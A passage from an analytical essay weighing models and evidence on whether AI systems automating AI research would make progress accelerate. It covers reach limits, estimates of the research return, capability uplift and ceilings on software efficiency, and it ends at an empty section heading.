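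Tao compared mathematics to climbing in a dark mountain range, where some walls are three feet high and others a mile. Mathematicians feel their way, make maps and look for a route up part of a wall. He likened AI tools to "jumping machines" that can jump two metres, higher than any human. Once people began using them, the machines soon cleared the walls that were low enough. Tao thought they might clear a few more after the next big advance in the models.

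Tao also said that in systematic studies AI tools solve perhaps 1% or 2% of problems. If every problem had that small chance of being solved on each attempt, more attempts would keep producing solutions, and three sweeps of 600 problems should have solved between 18 and 36. They solved none. These are rough figures from an interview, and Tao did not say how much computing power each sweep used, but they suggest that a few problems had been within the tools' reach and the rest were well outside it.

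Almost all of the 50 solved problems had practically no literature. The solutions typically combined an obscure technique with a known result. The problems were relatively easy partly because few people had tried to solve them.

Tao saw another difference between these tools and human collaborators. Humans can make partial progress on a problem, help others reach the same point and try again from there. The AI tools either solved a problem or failed, and a failed attempt left nothing to build on. If agents searching for AI improvements work in the same way, they will use up the improvements within reach without making the next search easier.

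Patel offered a more optimistic reading, arguing that once AI systems reach a certain level, they can tackle every problem at that level at once, which humans can't do. Tao agreed that AI excels at breadth and human experts at depth. Patel's reading is compatible with the apple-picking model, in which a plateau can follow a very large and fast gain.

In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), Tao cautioned that the successes were scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures". Announcements show which problems AI systems solved but rarely how many they tried, which makes it hard to judge from them what the systems can reach.

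More solutions soon followed. In late May, Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reported two significant ones from the past month. For one of them, the amateur mathematician Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, only the problem statement. The unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom had listed in April among the ten most important Erdős problems, was also solved soon after he posted the list. New solutions after a pause fit Tao's expectation for better models, although that conjecture was hardly an easy problem. Showing that newer models can reach more would require giving older models the same problems and the same budget.

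METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found a further rise in solutions to Erdős problems in 2026 and a sharp increase in the number attributed to AI. METR calls this very weak evidence of acceleration, because it had to use the year of the cited paper to estimate when each problem was solved. Yearly figures also can't show whether the solutions came in bursts after new models or at a steady pace.

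The Erdős problems are a good test of whether agents have a limited reach, but solving one does not make an AI system any better at solving the next. Solving a problem in AI research might, because the agents are improving the kind of system they are built from.

### When each harvest raises the next generation's reach

Cunningham and Shetty also give a version of the model with this feedback. Each period is one generation of AI models. Agents take every improvement within their reach, and humans have taken a share h of those above it. Reach is now a height, with 1 as the highest point that humans can reach. If the improvements are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that their density is 1, the total harvest is:

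harvest = λ + h × (1−λ)

The next generation's reach depends on that harvest:

next λ = β × max(0, harvest − minimum)

The minimum is the number of improvements needed before anyone can build a useful agent. Until humans pass it, they work alone with diminishing returns. Above the minimum, β measures how much each further improvement adds to what the next generation can reach.

Cunningham and Shetty conclude that agents can sustain progress by themselves only if density times β is greater than 1. Density is the number of improvements per unit of height around the agents' current reach. If reach rises by 0.01, agents gain 0.01 times the density in new improvements, and multiplying that number by β gives the next generation's extra reach. If this extra reach is more than 0.01, the gain grows from one generation to the next.

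This condition is exact only if humans have taken nothing above the agents' reach. Cunningham and Shetty hold h fixed when they state it, but a fixed h can still be large. If humans have already taken a share h of the improvements in the newly reachable band, agents find only the rest there. The extra reach in the next generation for each unit of extra reach in this one is then:

slope = β × density × (1−h)

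With β = 1.5 and a density of 1, the paper's condition holds. But if humans have already taken 40% of the higher improvements, the slope is 0.9, and each generation's gain is smaller than the previous generation's.

The outcome also depends on the starting point. The table uses β = 1.5, a minimum of 0.2 and an even spread of improvements. It assumes that a laboratory keeps its old agents if the new ones would be worse.

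| Generation | Reach from 0.7, h = 0 | Reach from 0.5, h = 0 | Reach from 0.5, h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.18 |

In the first two cases the slope is 1.5. Agents that start with a reach of 0.7 improve by 0.05, then 0.075, then 0.11. Agents that start at 0.5 harvest too little to build a better successor, so the formula gives the next generation a reach of 0.45. The dividing line is 0.6, where each generation harvests just enough to produce another with the same reach. Meeting the paper's condition is therefore not enough for progress to continue.

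The last column shows that agents can overtake humans even when the slope is below 1. Human discoveries lower the slope to 0.9, but they also add to the harvest, which puts the weaker agents well above the minimum. The agents' gains shrink by a tenth each generation, but they still pass the human limit of 1 in the fourth generation. Progress after that depends on whether there are improvements that no human could find.

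The even spread of improvements is a simplifying assumption. If improvements become sparser above a certain height, the slope can fall below 1 there, and a period of accelerating progress can end. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept and do not estimate β, the minimum or the density, so it does not predict whether real AI systems are above or below the dividing line.

### What the model leaves out

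The model assumes that the chance of finding one improvement does not depend on which others have already been found. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that humans direct their attention, and say it is unclear how much this would change their results. They see apple-picking as a simplified version of searching a hilly landscape, and suspect that AI agents are good at climbing nearby hills and worse at finding distant ones. The apple-picking model leaves out the possibility that climbing one hill can reveal another.

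The model also leaves out the shortage of computing power for experiments, though s_A can represent part of it, since expensive trials mean fewer discoveries for the same money. If the cost of trials lowered s_A from 10 to 1.5, agents would start at a rate of 0.9. That is below the human rate of 1, so using them would not be worthwhile even though 60% of the improvements were within their reach. But s_A does not capture a fixed supply of chips, which extra spending could not enlarge in the short run.

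The sharp upper limit on reach is another simplification. Agents find improvements just below the limit as quickly as they do lower down, but never find any above it. If their chances fell gradually with height, more spending would keep producing improvements at a declining rate, much as in Jones's equation. In a short experiment, this slow decline could easily look like a plateau.

The most important omission is renewal. Cunningham and Shetty say that each human discovery opens up room for agents to make discoveries, but they assume this away in the model. A new training method, for example, comes with settings that an agent can tune. The following extension is not in their article. Suppose that each improvement agents find creates, on average, q new ones within their reach. If agents search until nothing reachable is left, and q is below 1, the total they find is:

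total found by agents = λ / (1−q)

With λ = 0.6, a q of 0.25 raises the total from 0.6 to 0.8, and a q of 0.5 raises it to 1.2, which is more than the original stock. At q = 1 or above, the plateau disappears because agents create reachable improvements at least as fast as they use them up.

This q is stricter than Yudkowsky's multiplication factor, which would count every further improvement that a discovery leads to, whoever finds it. Suppose each improvement creates three more, but agents can find only one in six of them. Then q is 0.5 and the agents eventually stop, although the supply of opportunities keeps growing. Agents can therefore plateau even when opportunities are renewed, because only humans or a later model could find the ones that remain.

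Human discoveries can also let agents that have reached a plateau start finding improvements again. In the original model, agents that have found every improvement within their reach would still find nothing new after a year of human research. If that research renews the supply, the same agents could find more improvements without becoming more capable themselves.

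## The view that rising difficulty competes with rising capability

A third view holds that an agent's gains have no fixed limit, unlike in the apple-picking model, where they stop at the limit of its reach. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, but the AI systems looking for improvements also get better, and progress speeds up or slows down depending on whether capability or difficulty rises faster. Most economic models of AI research take this form. They reduce the question to the size of r, the return to research, which must exceed 1 in the standard research equation for progress to accelerate.

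Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1, as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson show in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In their model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the first five still take only about ten months in total and make AI software about 30 times more efficient. If r is 3, the first five take about ten weeks.

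### Research can get harder and still speed up

The best-known evidence that research gets harder is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors took ever more research effort. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho reanalysed their figures for the United States as a whole, which measure progress by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by an average of 1.41% a year, or about 2.5-fold in total, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year, or nearly 30-fold.

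Dividing one growth rate by the other gives an r of about 0.27, and Bloom and colleagues estimate about 0.32. If AI research had a return that low, AI systems working on fixed hardware would make slower and slower progress.

But falling research productivity only shows that b, the rate at which research gets harder, is above zero, which does not by itself imply a low r. Progress can still accelerate if b is smaller than a, the exponent on research effort. Computer chips are the clearest example. Forethought cites estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending has halved the cost of computing power about seven times, or about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. These figures may be somewhat too high, but they put r far above 1 in an industry where Bloom and colleagues found research getting harder. Thorstad's figures on new drugs also don't by themselves imply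 a low r, which limits them as evidence against runaway self-improvement.

Erdil and colleagues also doubt how much the American data can show. Bloom and colleagues estimated research effort by dividing investment in intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men, although college graduates in 2015 differed a good deal from those in 1949. Effort and productivity also rose so closely together that 67 years of data give only about as much information about a and b separately as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not statistically rule out that this measure of research effort had no effect on productivity. When they assumed some positive effect, they estimated r at 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.06, but that precision depends on the measure having counted the right research.

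### Estimates of r for software

For software, Erdil and colleagues had better data on Stockfish, a free chess program constantly updated since 2013. They converted its playing strength into efficiency, counting a gain of about 99 rating points as a doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on the platform where developers try proposed changes. This makes chess an unusually close parallel to an AI agent's search, because the input is trials rather than people.

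Stockfish's progress was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted a version of the research equation that allows for random jumps, and estimated r at about 0.83. The standard error is 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

The table compares this estimate with others, most of which come from the research group Epoch AI, as reported by Forethought. The estimate for language models is a later one that appears in a comparison of published values in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

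| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed to train game-playing AI | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Graphics chips | about 5 |

The estimates closest to today's AI are above 1, but the range for image recognition (0.8 to 2.4) extends below 1, and the range for language models (1.1 to 3.2) starts only slightly above it. These ranges also assume that research effort was measured correctly. The image-recognition estimate uses the number of researchers in the field as its measure, so it would be wrong if the average researcher became better or worse over the period.

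Forethought adjusts the estimates in both directions. Most of the estimates cover only training efficiency. Better prompting, fine-tuning and supporting software multiply those gains, and some advances let AI do things it could not do before at any price. Forethought thinks each of these corrections could increase r by up to a factor of two, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for experiments and AI systems doing research on fixed hardware would not. This reduction matters more than any of the measured values because it moves the lower end of the range below 1, and it rests on judgement rather than data.

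### When researchers duplicate one another's work

If two researchers try the same idea, the second adds little. A value of a below 1 in the research equation represents this duplication. At a = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries only ten times as fast. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, although they could not estimate a precisely from their own data for the American economy.

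Duplication affects AI research more than the threshold of r = 1 suggests. An r estimated from the ratio of growth rates already includes past duplication, because the ratio measures a/b as a whole. But for a given r, more duplication still makes progress accelerate more slowly. With r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.71 times as long as the last if there is no duplication, and 0.84 times as long if a = 0.5. Forethought's projections leave duplication out.

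AI agents might duplicate more work than people did, which could slow progress. Suppose that past human research had a = 1 and b = 0.8, so that r was 1.25. Thousands of copies of one model might tend to try the same things, which could lower a to 0.6. If improvements kept getting harder at the same rate, r would fall to 0.75 and progress would slow down. But agents might instead duplicate less work than people do, because they can search a shared record of every failed trial. Estimates from human research cannot show which effect is larger.

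### How fast AI algorithms improve

Any estimate of r also needs a figure for how fast algorithms improve, and the published figures differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues collect several. The best-known study, by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that pre-training efficiency rose nearly threefold a year. Other studies measure efficiency at different scales, include work done after pre-training, or track the cost of running a finished model.

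The next table shows the r that each figure would imply if research effort tripled every year, roughly as fast as the chips and staff of AI companies have grown.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pre-training the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pre-training, Ho and colleagues | about 3-fold | 1.0 |
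| Running a model, at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.1 |
| The whole development process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training and running, Forethought's judgement | 4-fold | 1.3 |
| The whole development process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Even a single row's estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval runs from about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year, which would put r anywhere between 0.5 and 1.7. Averaging the rows would not give a better estimate, because they measure different things. Pre-training counts toward recursive self-improvement only if it yields AI that does better research, and a cheaper model counts only if someone uses it for research.

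### How much a better model has to speed up research

Even a high r is not enough by itself, because Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration multiplies it by two other elasticities:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Models trained with twice as much compute score about 4.5 points higher. The paper gives this as an elasticity of 6.5, the number of points gained when compute rises by a factor of 2.72. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling compute, so it should also add about 4.5 points.

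With r = 1, research effort has to double whenever efficiency doubles. The 4.5 points must therefore double research effort between them, so each point has to add about 15% (ln 2 / 4.5 ≈ 0.154). Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has actually raised engineers' productivity, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. They assume zero uplift at that time because studies disagreed on whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% a point, well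 short of 15%.

The comparison depends heavily on r, as the table shows.

| r | Extra research effort needed per point | Total uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 137-fold |
| 1 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 1.5 | 10% | 5-fold |
| 2 | 8% | 3.4-fold |

The reported uplift would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration if r is above about 1.8, but it falls far short if r is 0.5. Forethought's range for fixed hardware, 0.5 to 2, includes both cases, so only someone who already believes that r is near 1 can conclude from the calibration that the uplift is not yet enough.

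That belief has weak support. Cunningham and colleagues get r = 1 by assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They do not know how laboratories divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. They also leave out recent growth in the use of agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency gains have not sped up to match, r is below 1.

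The evidence for the fourfold uplift is weaker still. Engineers estimated their own productivity gains in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, but the calculation uses a different model's score. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point.

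Engineers are also only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour contributes to research in proportion to its cost, quadrupling its productivity multiplies total research effort by only 1.6. That is an increase of about 3% per point, a fifth of what acceleration would need at r = 1.

### The case that the loop is far too weak

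Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, came to a similar conclusion in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research on its own eventually, but thinks that AI too will face diminishing returns. He thinks only a major conceptual breakthrough would lead to runaway progress.

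Naam's most useful evidence is OpenAI's record of its models' performance on internal research tasks. The models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and the task length for July was close to the seven-month average. But on METR's coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people three hours. Naam calculates from the Epoch index score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it should manage about four hours, 16 times as long as OpenAI's models managed on real research.

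He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, but the gap is still a reason to discount any calculation that treats benchmark scores as a measure of research ability, including the 15% threshold. The lack of growth is harder to interpret, because OpenAI's staff may have given the models harder tasks as the models improved. That would keep the success rate level even while the models became more useful.

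The main reply to the sceptics is that each point of capability seems to raise research productivity more than it used to. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised it far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was much use to researchers. An average over 16 points doesn't show this kind of change. If the last eight points brought all of the uplift, each of them would have added about 17%, just above the threshold at r = 1.

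This is a good objection to projecting the 9% forward, but it does not show that the current figure is above 15%, because nobody has measured the uplift from one model to the next. It also relies on the same self-reported fourfold gain. With 3% a point instead of 9%, assigning all the uplift to the last eight points gives only 6%.

Most forecasters have taken a middle position. In a METR study of August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Skilled general forecasters gave 8%. Both groups made their forecasts before most of the uplift that laboratories now report, so their estimates might be higher today.

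### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The research equation treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, if this were true, some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same error, the equation treats enough copies of a weak AI model as equivalent to a strong one.

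Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks within its ability. Extra work on one task can only partly make up for too little on another, and Tadepalli's central value for this trade-off leads to a limit on total research:

maximum research = human research / (share of tasks only humans can do)^2.56

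If AI can do half the tasks, research cannot exceed about six times what humans would achieve alone, however cheap AI becomes. Compute separately limits total research to the work of the humans plus the work the available chips can supply, however many tasks AI can do. The table gives total research, as a multiple of what humans would achieve alone, for two shares of tasks AI can do and two amounts of compute.

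| Share of tasks AI can do | AI supplies 9 times the human workforce | AI supplies 99 times the human workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 68 |

Making AI 11 times more efficient raises research by less than a third if half the tasks still need a human. Extending AI to 90% of tasks without making it more efficient raises research to 10, and extending it further would add nothing, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks. Doing both raises research to 68.

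Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires the returns for efficiency and capability to both be above 1. Tadepalli estimates that each year AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient and the number of laboratory staff grows about 2.4-fold. The return for efficiency is the ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% success. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more compute. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work. Combining this estimate with the limit set by human-only tasks gives a return of 3.45.

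Neither figure is precise. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from the ranges in the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, and efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability of acceleration, because it depends on the choice of ranges. The draws are more useful for showing what to measure, since the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the variation in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

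Nearly all estimates of r measure efficiency, usually in training, so a value above 1 meets at most one of the two conditions. Capability in Tadepalli's model plays much the same role as reach in the apple-picking model, but the apple-picking model assumes there is enough AI labour to search everything within reach.

The high return for capability is uncertain because it assumes that AI's ability to do research grows as fast as its performance on METR's tasks. A constant gap between the two would not affect the calculation, which uses only the growth rate. But if the time horizon on real research tasks took longer than about 15 months to double, the return would fall below 1. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing no growth, which would put the return below that threshold, although the data cover only seven months at one company.

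Tadepalli's model has gaps too. It omits the compute that laboratories use for experiments, and it assumes that some tasks always need a human. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only a cheaper way of doing the same task, so it would not capture an acceleration that depended on better judgement than people have.

### What past research cannot show

Every estimate of r is based on past improvements. Using these estimates to predict future progress assumes that the remaining improvements resemble past ones, and there are reasons to think the estimates could be too high or too low. Some past gains can happen only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data. Researchers also had new hardware every year, and Forethought suggests that they may have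 been collecting the easy improvements at each new scale of computing power. If so, past values of r are too high for AI systems working with a fixed stock of chips.

The history of Stockfish suggests the opposite. A value of r fitted to its progress before 2020 would have missed the jump that came when it adopted a neural network. Erdil and colleagues could allow for such jumps in their model because one had already happened, but the data contain too few jumps to estimate how often to expect them.

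The return r can also depend on who is searching, as in the apple-picking model. A value taken from human research would be too high for agents near the limit of their reach, and too low for AI systems able to find improvements that people never would. For any searcher, r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best performance the hardware allows, so how long a high return could last depends on how far software is from that maximum.

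## How much room for improvement is left

Software has a ceiling, which is the best performance possible on given hardware. For example, no program could make a pocket calculator do the work of a leading scientist. If the ceiling is close, AI systems could use up most of the remaining improvements soon after they take over research. If it is far away, the return to research, r, will matter more than the ceiling for a long time.

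### Estimating the distance to the ceiling

The most detailed estimate comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden. They start from the first AI able to do all the research at an AI company and ask how much more efficient its training could become.

Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. By one estimate, a brain does about 10^24 arithmetic operations over a lifetime of learning. They suppose that training the AI takes 10^28, which would make human learning 10,000 times as efficient. To allow for uncertainty, they widen this to between 100 and 1 million times.

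Human learning is not the limit either. The table lists the ways in which they think a learning system could beat it.

| Possible advantage over human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000-fold |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100-fold |
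| Combining the strengths of different human brains | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30-fold |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10-fold |

Multiplying these gives about 7,000 at the low end and 90 trillion at the high end, or 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper figure from 14 factors of ten to 10, because it seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten.

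The largest item in the table applies a rule about language models to the brain. According to the rule, a model should train on about 20 pieces of text for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, but at one data point a second it would take in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, two million times too few. If the rule held for brains, a smaller network with more data could match human performance with about 30,000 times less computing. But a second of sight and sound could just as easily count as a million data points, which would almost eliminate the shortage.

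Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the other items are guesses, and they call the distance to the ceiling a massive uncertainty. Their range is also far larger than anything in the historical record. The 700-fold gain since 2019 in training a model to GPT-2's level is a little under three factors of ten. The difference makes the upper half of their range hard to trust, but the record doesn't show that the ceiling is near.

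### How the ceiling changes an acceleration

Forethought's model accounts for the ceiling by lowering r by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, the median guess, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress slows from then on.

The next table applies these equations to the first year after AI takes over research, holding the supply of chips fixed. It assumes that AI initially speeds up software progress eightfold, which is Forethought's median guess. Each entry shows roughly how many years the same progress would take at the recent rate, counting both software and hardware. A tenfold increase in effective compute counts as one year because that is about how much it has recently grown each year.

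| r at the start | Ceiling 6 factors of ten away | 11 away | 16 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2.4 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

When r is 0.6, the distance to the ceiling makes almost no difference, because research becomes too hard long before software reaches it. When r is 2.4, the ceiling is the main limit, and AI makes most of the available progress in a single year.

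Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn from its ranges. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of progress happened in one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. Fitting ten years of progress into one requires a ceiling more than ten orders of magnitude away and an r that stays high until software is close to that ceiling. Thirty years would require either a ceiling 30 orders of magnitude away or a completely different kind of AI.

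The steady fall in r is an assumption, and Forethought says it could be wrong in either direction. Returns could drop much earlier if the remaining improvements need very large experiments, or they could hold up until the last factor of ten. Weaker AI systems may also have taken many of the easy improvements before full automation. A version of the model that includes this gradual build-up gives similar or larger accelerations, but it also starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling. Forethought notes that the researchers Erdil and Barnett doubt the acceleration would last more than one factor of ten.

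### Hardware has limits of its own

A ceiling on software improvement applies to a given set of chips, so better chips would raise it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how far AI could improve software, chip design and chip production. The table gives these estimates, which Forethought calls very rough.

| What AI improves | Room for growth (factors of ten) | Main delay | Chance that this process alone accelerates |
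|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | Months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | 6 | Months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% |
| Chip production | 5 | Years to build new factories | 80% |

The software figure comes from the same comparison with human learning, so it does not independently confirm the range of 6 to 16. Only about two of the six factors of ten for chip technology are possible with the current kind of chip. The rest would require approaching Landauer's limit, a physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. The production figure assumes that all the energy comes from Earth. Capturing the sun's entire output would add nine factors of ten.

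These estimates matter most if software improvements run out first. In one scenario that Forethought considers plausible, software quickly improves about a thousandfold before its progress slows. Even with software near its limit, progress in AI could later speed up again as AI systems design chips and robots build factories. This second acceleration would start more slowly, because factories take years to build, but it would have more room to continue.

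### Some parts of AI reach their limits sooner

A single estimate for all software doesn't show how widely the room for improvement varies between its parts. As two earlier examples showed, a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed, and unlimited progress on one of two training steps that use equal compute only doubles overall efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues use the two-step example to explain why an acceleration may be only a temporary growth spurt. When AI makes one step 1% more efficient, overall efficiency rises by 1% times that step's share of the total compute:

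growth rate of A = share × growth rate of A₂, where share = A₁ / (A₁ + A₂)

As before, A₂ is the efficiency of the step that AI improves and A₁ is the efficiency of the neglected step, so the share shrinks as A₂ rises.

Suppose the step that AI can improve takes 91% of the compute at first, r for that step is 2 (a = 1, b = 0.5), and research effort rises in proportion to overall efficiency. Each row of the table is one doubling of A₂.

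| Doublings of A₂ | Share of compute | Overall efficiency (start = 1) | Growth rate of A (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 83% | 1.8 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 71% | 3.1 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 56% | 4.9 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 38% | 6.8 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 24% | 8.4 | 0.39 |

Overall progress speeds up by about a quarter and then slows, although r for the improved step never changes. The total gain cannot exceed a factor of 11. When a = 1, overall progress accelerates only while the improved step takes more than (1 + b)/2 of the compute, which is 75% here. Even if that step never got harder to improve, it would have to take more than half. Progress can speed up again if AI becomes able to improve the other step too.

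Someone watching the first two doublings could easily mistake them for the start of a lasting acceleration. To tell the difference, they would need to know which parts of the process AI was improving and what share of the total cost those parts made up.

### Problems with no best program

Some mathematical results seem to bear directly on whether there is a limit to how much software can improve. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) summarises one of them, Blum's speed-up theorem. By this theorem, some problems have no fastest program, because an endless series of larger programs solves them faster and faster.

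The theorem shows that some problems have no best program. But no algorithm can generate the whole series of faster and faster programs for such a problem, so a self-improving AI could not simply produce them one after another. The theorem also does not show that training an AI system is a problem of this kind.

Universal search seems to support the opposite conclusion, that the best possible program already exists. Leonid Levin published a version in 1973 for problems whose answers are quick to check. It runs every possible program at once and gives shorter programs more time. A program that is l bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the total. If the best program takes time t, including the time to check its answer, Levin's method takes at most:

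2^l × t

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives this bound alongside a later one by Hutter. For a given program, the factor 2^l doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so Levin's method is the best possible up to a constant factor. But if the best program is only 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, that factor is about 10^30.

Hutter's algorithm removes most of this multiplication. It spends 10% of its time searching through proofs for programs that provably solve the problem, another 10% working out how long those programs would take, and the remaining 80% running the one that currently looks fastest. For large enough problems, it is usually at most five times slower than the fastest program that has a proof of correctness and an easily calculated time limit. If someone could prove that a much faster way to multiply matrices works,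 the algorithm would eventually find it without help.

The extra computation becomes a fixed delay while the algorithm looks for the proof. If the proof is 1,000 bits long, the bound on this delay is more than 10^300 steps, far more than any computer could perform. Hutter calls the constants tremendous. He also notes that the method does not help with poorly specified problems. Building a better AI researcher is one of these, since nobody has a formal specification of one.

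An algorithm can therefore be optimal in theory and still leave almost all practical improvements to be made. Universal search is optimal only if constant factors are ignored, but those factors are what matter in AI research. Cutting the compute needed for training by a factor of a thousand would be an enormous advance, even though it would change only a constant.

### Whether a program can exceed itself

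In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy lists many reasons why self-improvement might be limited. Some are clearly true but concern limits that are distant, such as the physical limits on computation, or narrow, such as the fact that a program that already plays checkers perfectly cannot get better at it. Neither example shows how close AI systems are to the limits of research ability.

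Yampolskiy also offers an informal proof that self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, and then rewrites itself so that it can. The rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, so the original program could solve it, which is a contradiction. In his words, an agent that can produce a more intelligent one "would already be as capable as that new agent".

This argument confuses what a program can do now with what it can eventually do by building something else. An engineer who cannot multiply twenty-digit numbers in a second can build a calculator that does. The argument shows that a closed program cannot go beyond what it could ever compute, but it does not rule out the program becoming vastly faster.

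A more careful result, which Yampolskiy credits to Mahoney, is based on a program's algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reconstruct it. If a program rewrites itself with no outside input, running the first version through n rounds reproduces version n. A description of version n therefore needs only the first version and the number n, which adds about log₂ n bits, or about 20 bits for a million rounds.

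Yampolskiy concludes that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice, but a short description can produce a very capable program. The rules of chess and the training program for DeepMind's AlphaZero are both short, yet the system learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself. Mahoney's result limits how much new information a closed system can create, but not how much more useful its existing information can become through computing.

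Other obstacles on the list concern how to tell whether a change is an improvement. Rice's theorem implies that no general test can decide whether an arbitrary program has a property such as high intelligence. Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a particular purpose avoid this problem. Laboratories can also test a new model on sample tasks, which can be misleading but does not require a proof about every possible program.

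### Training without an outside signal

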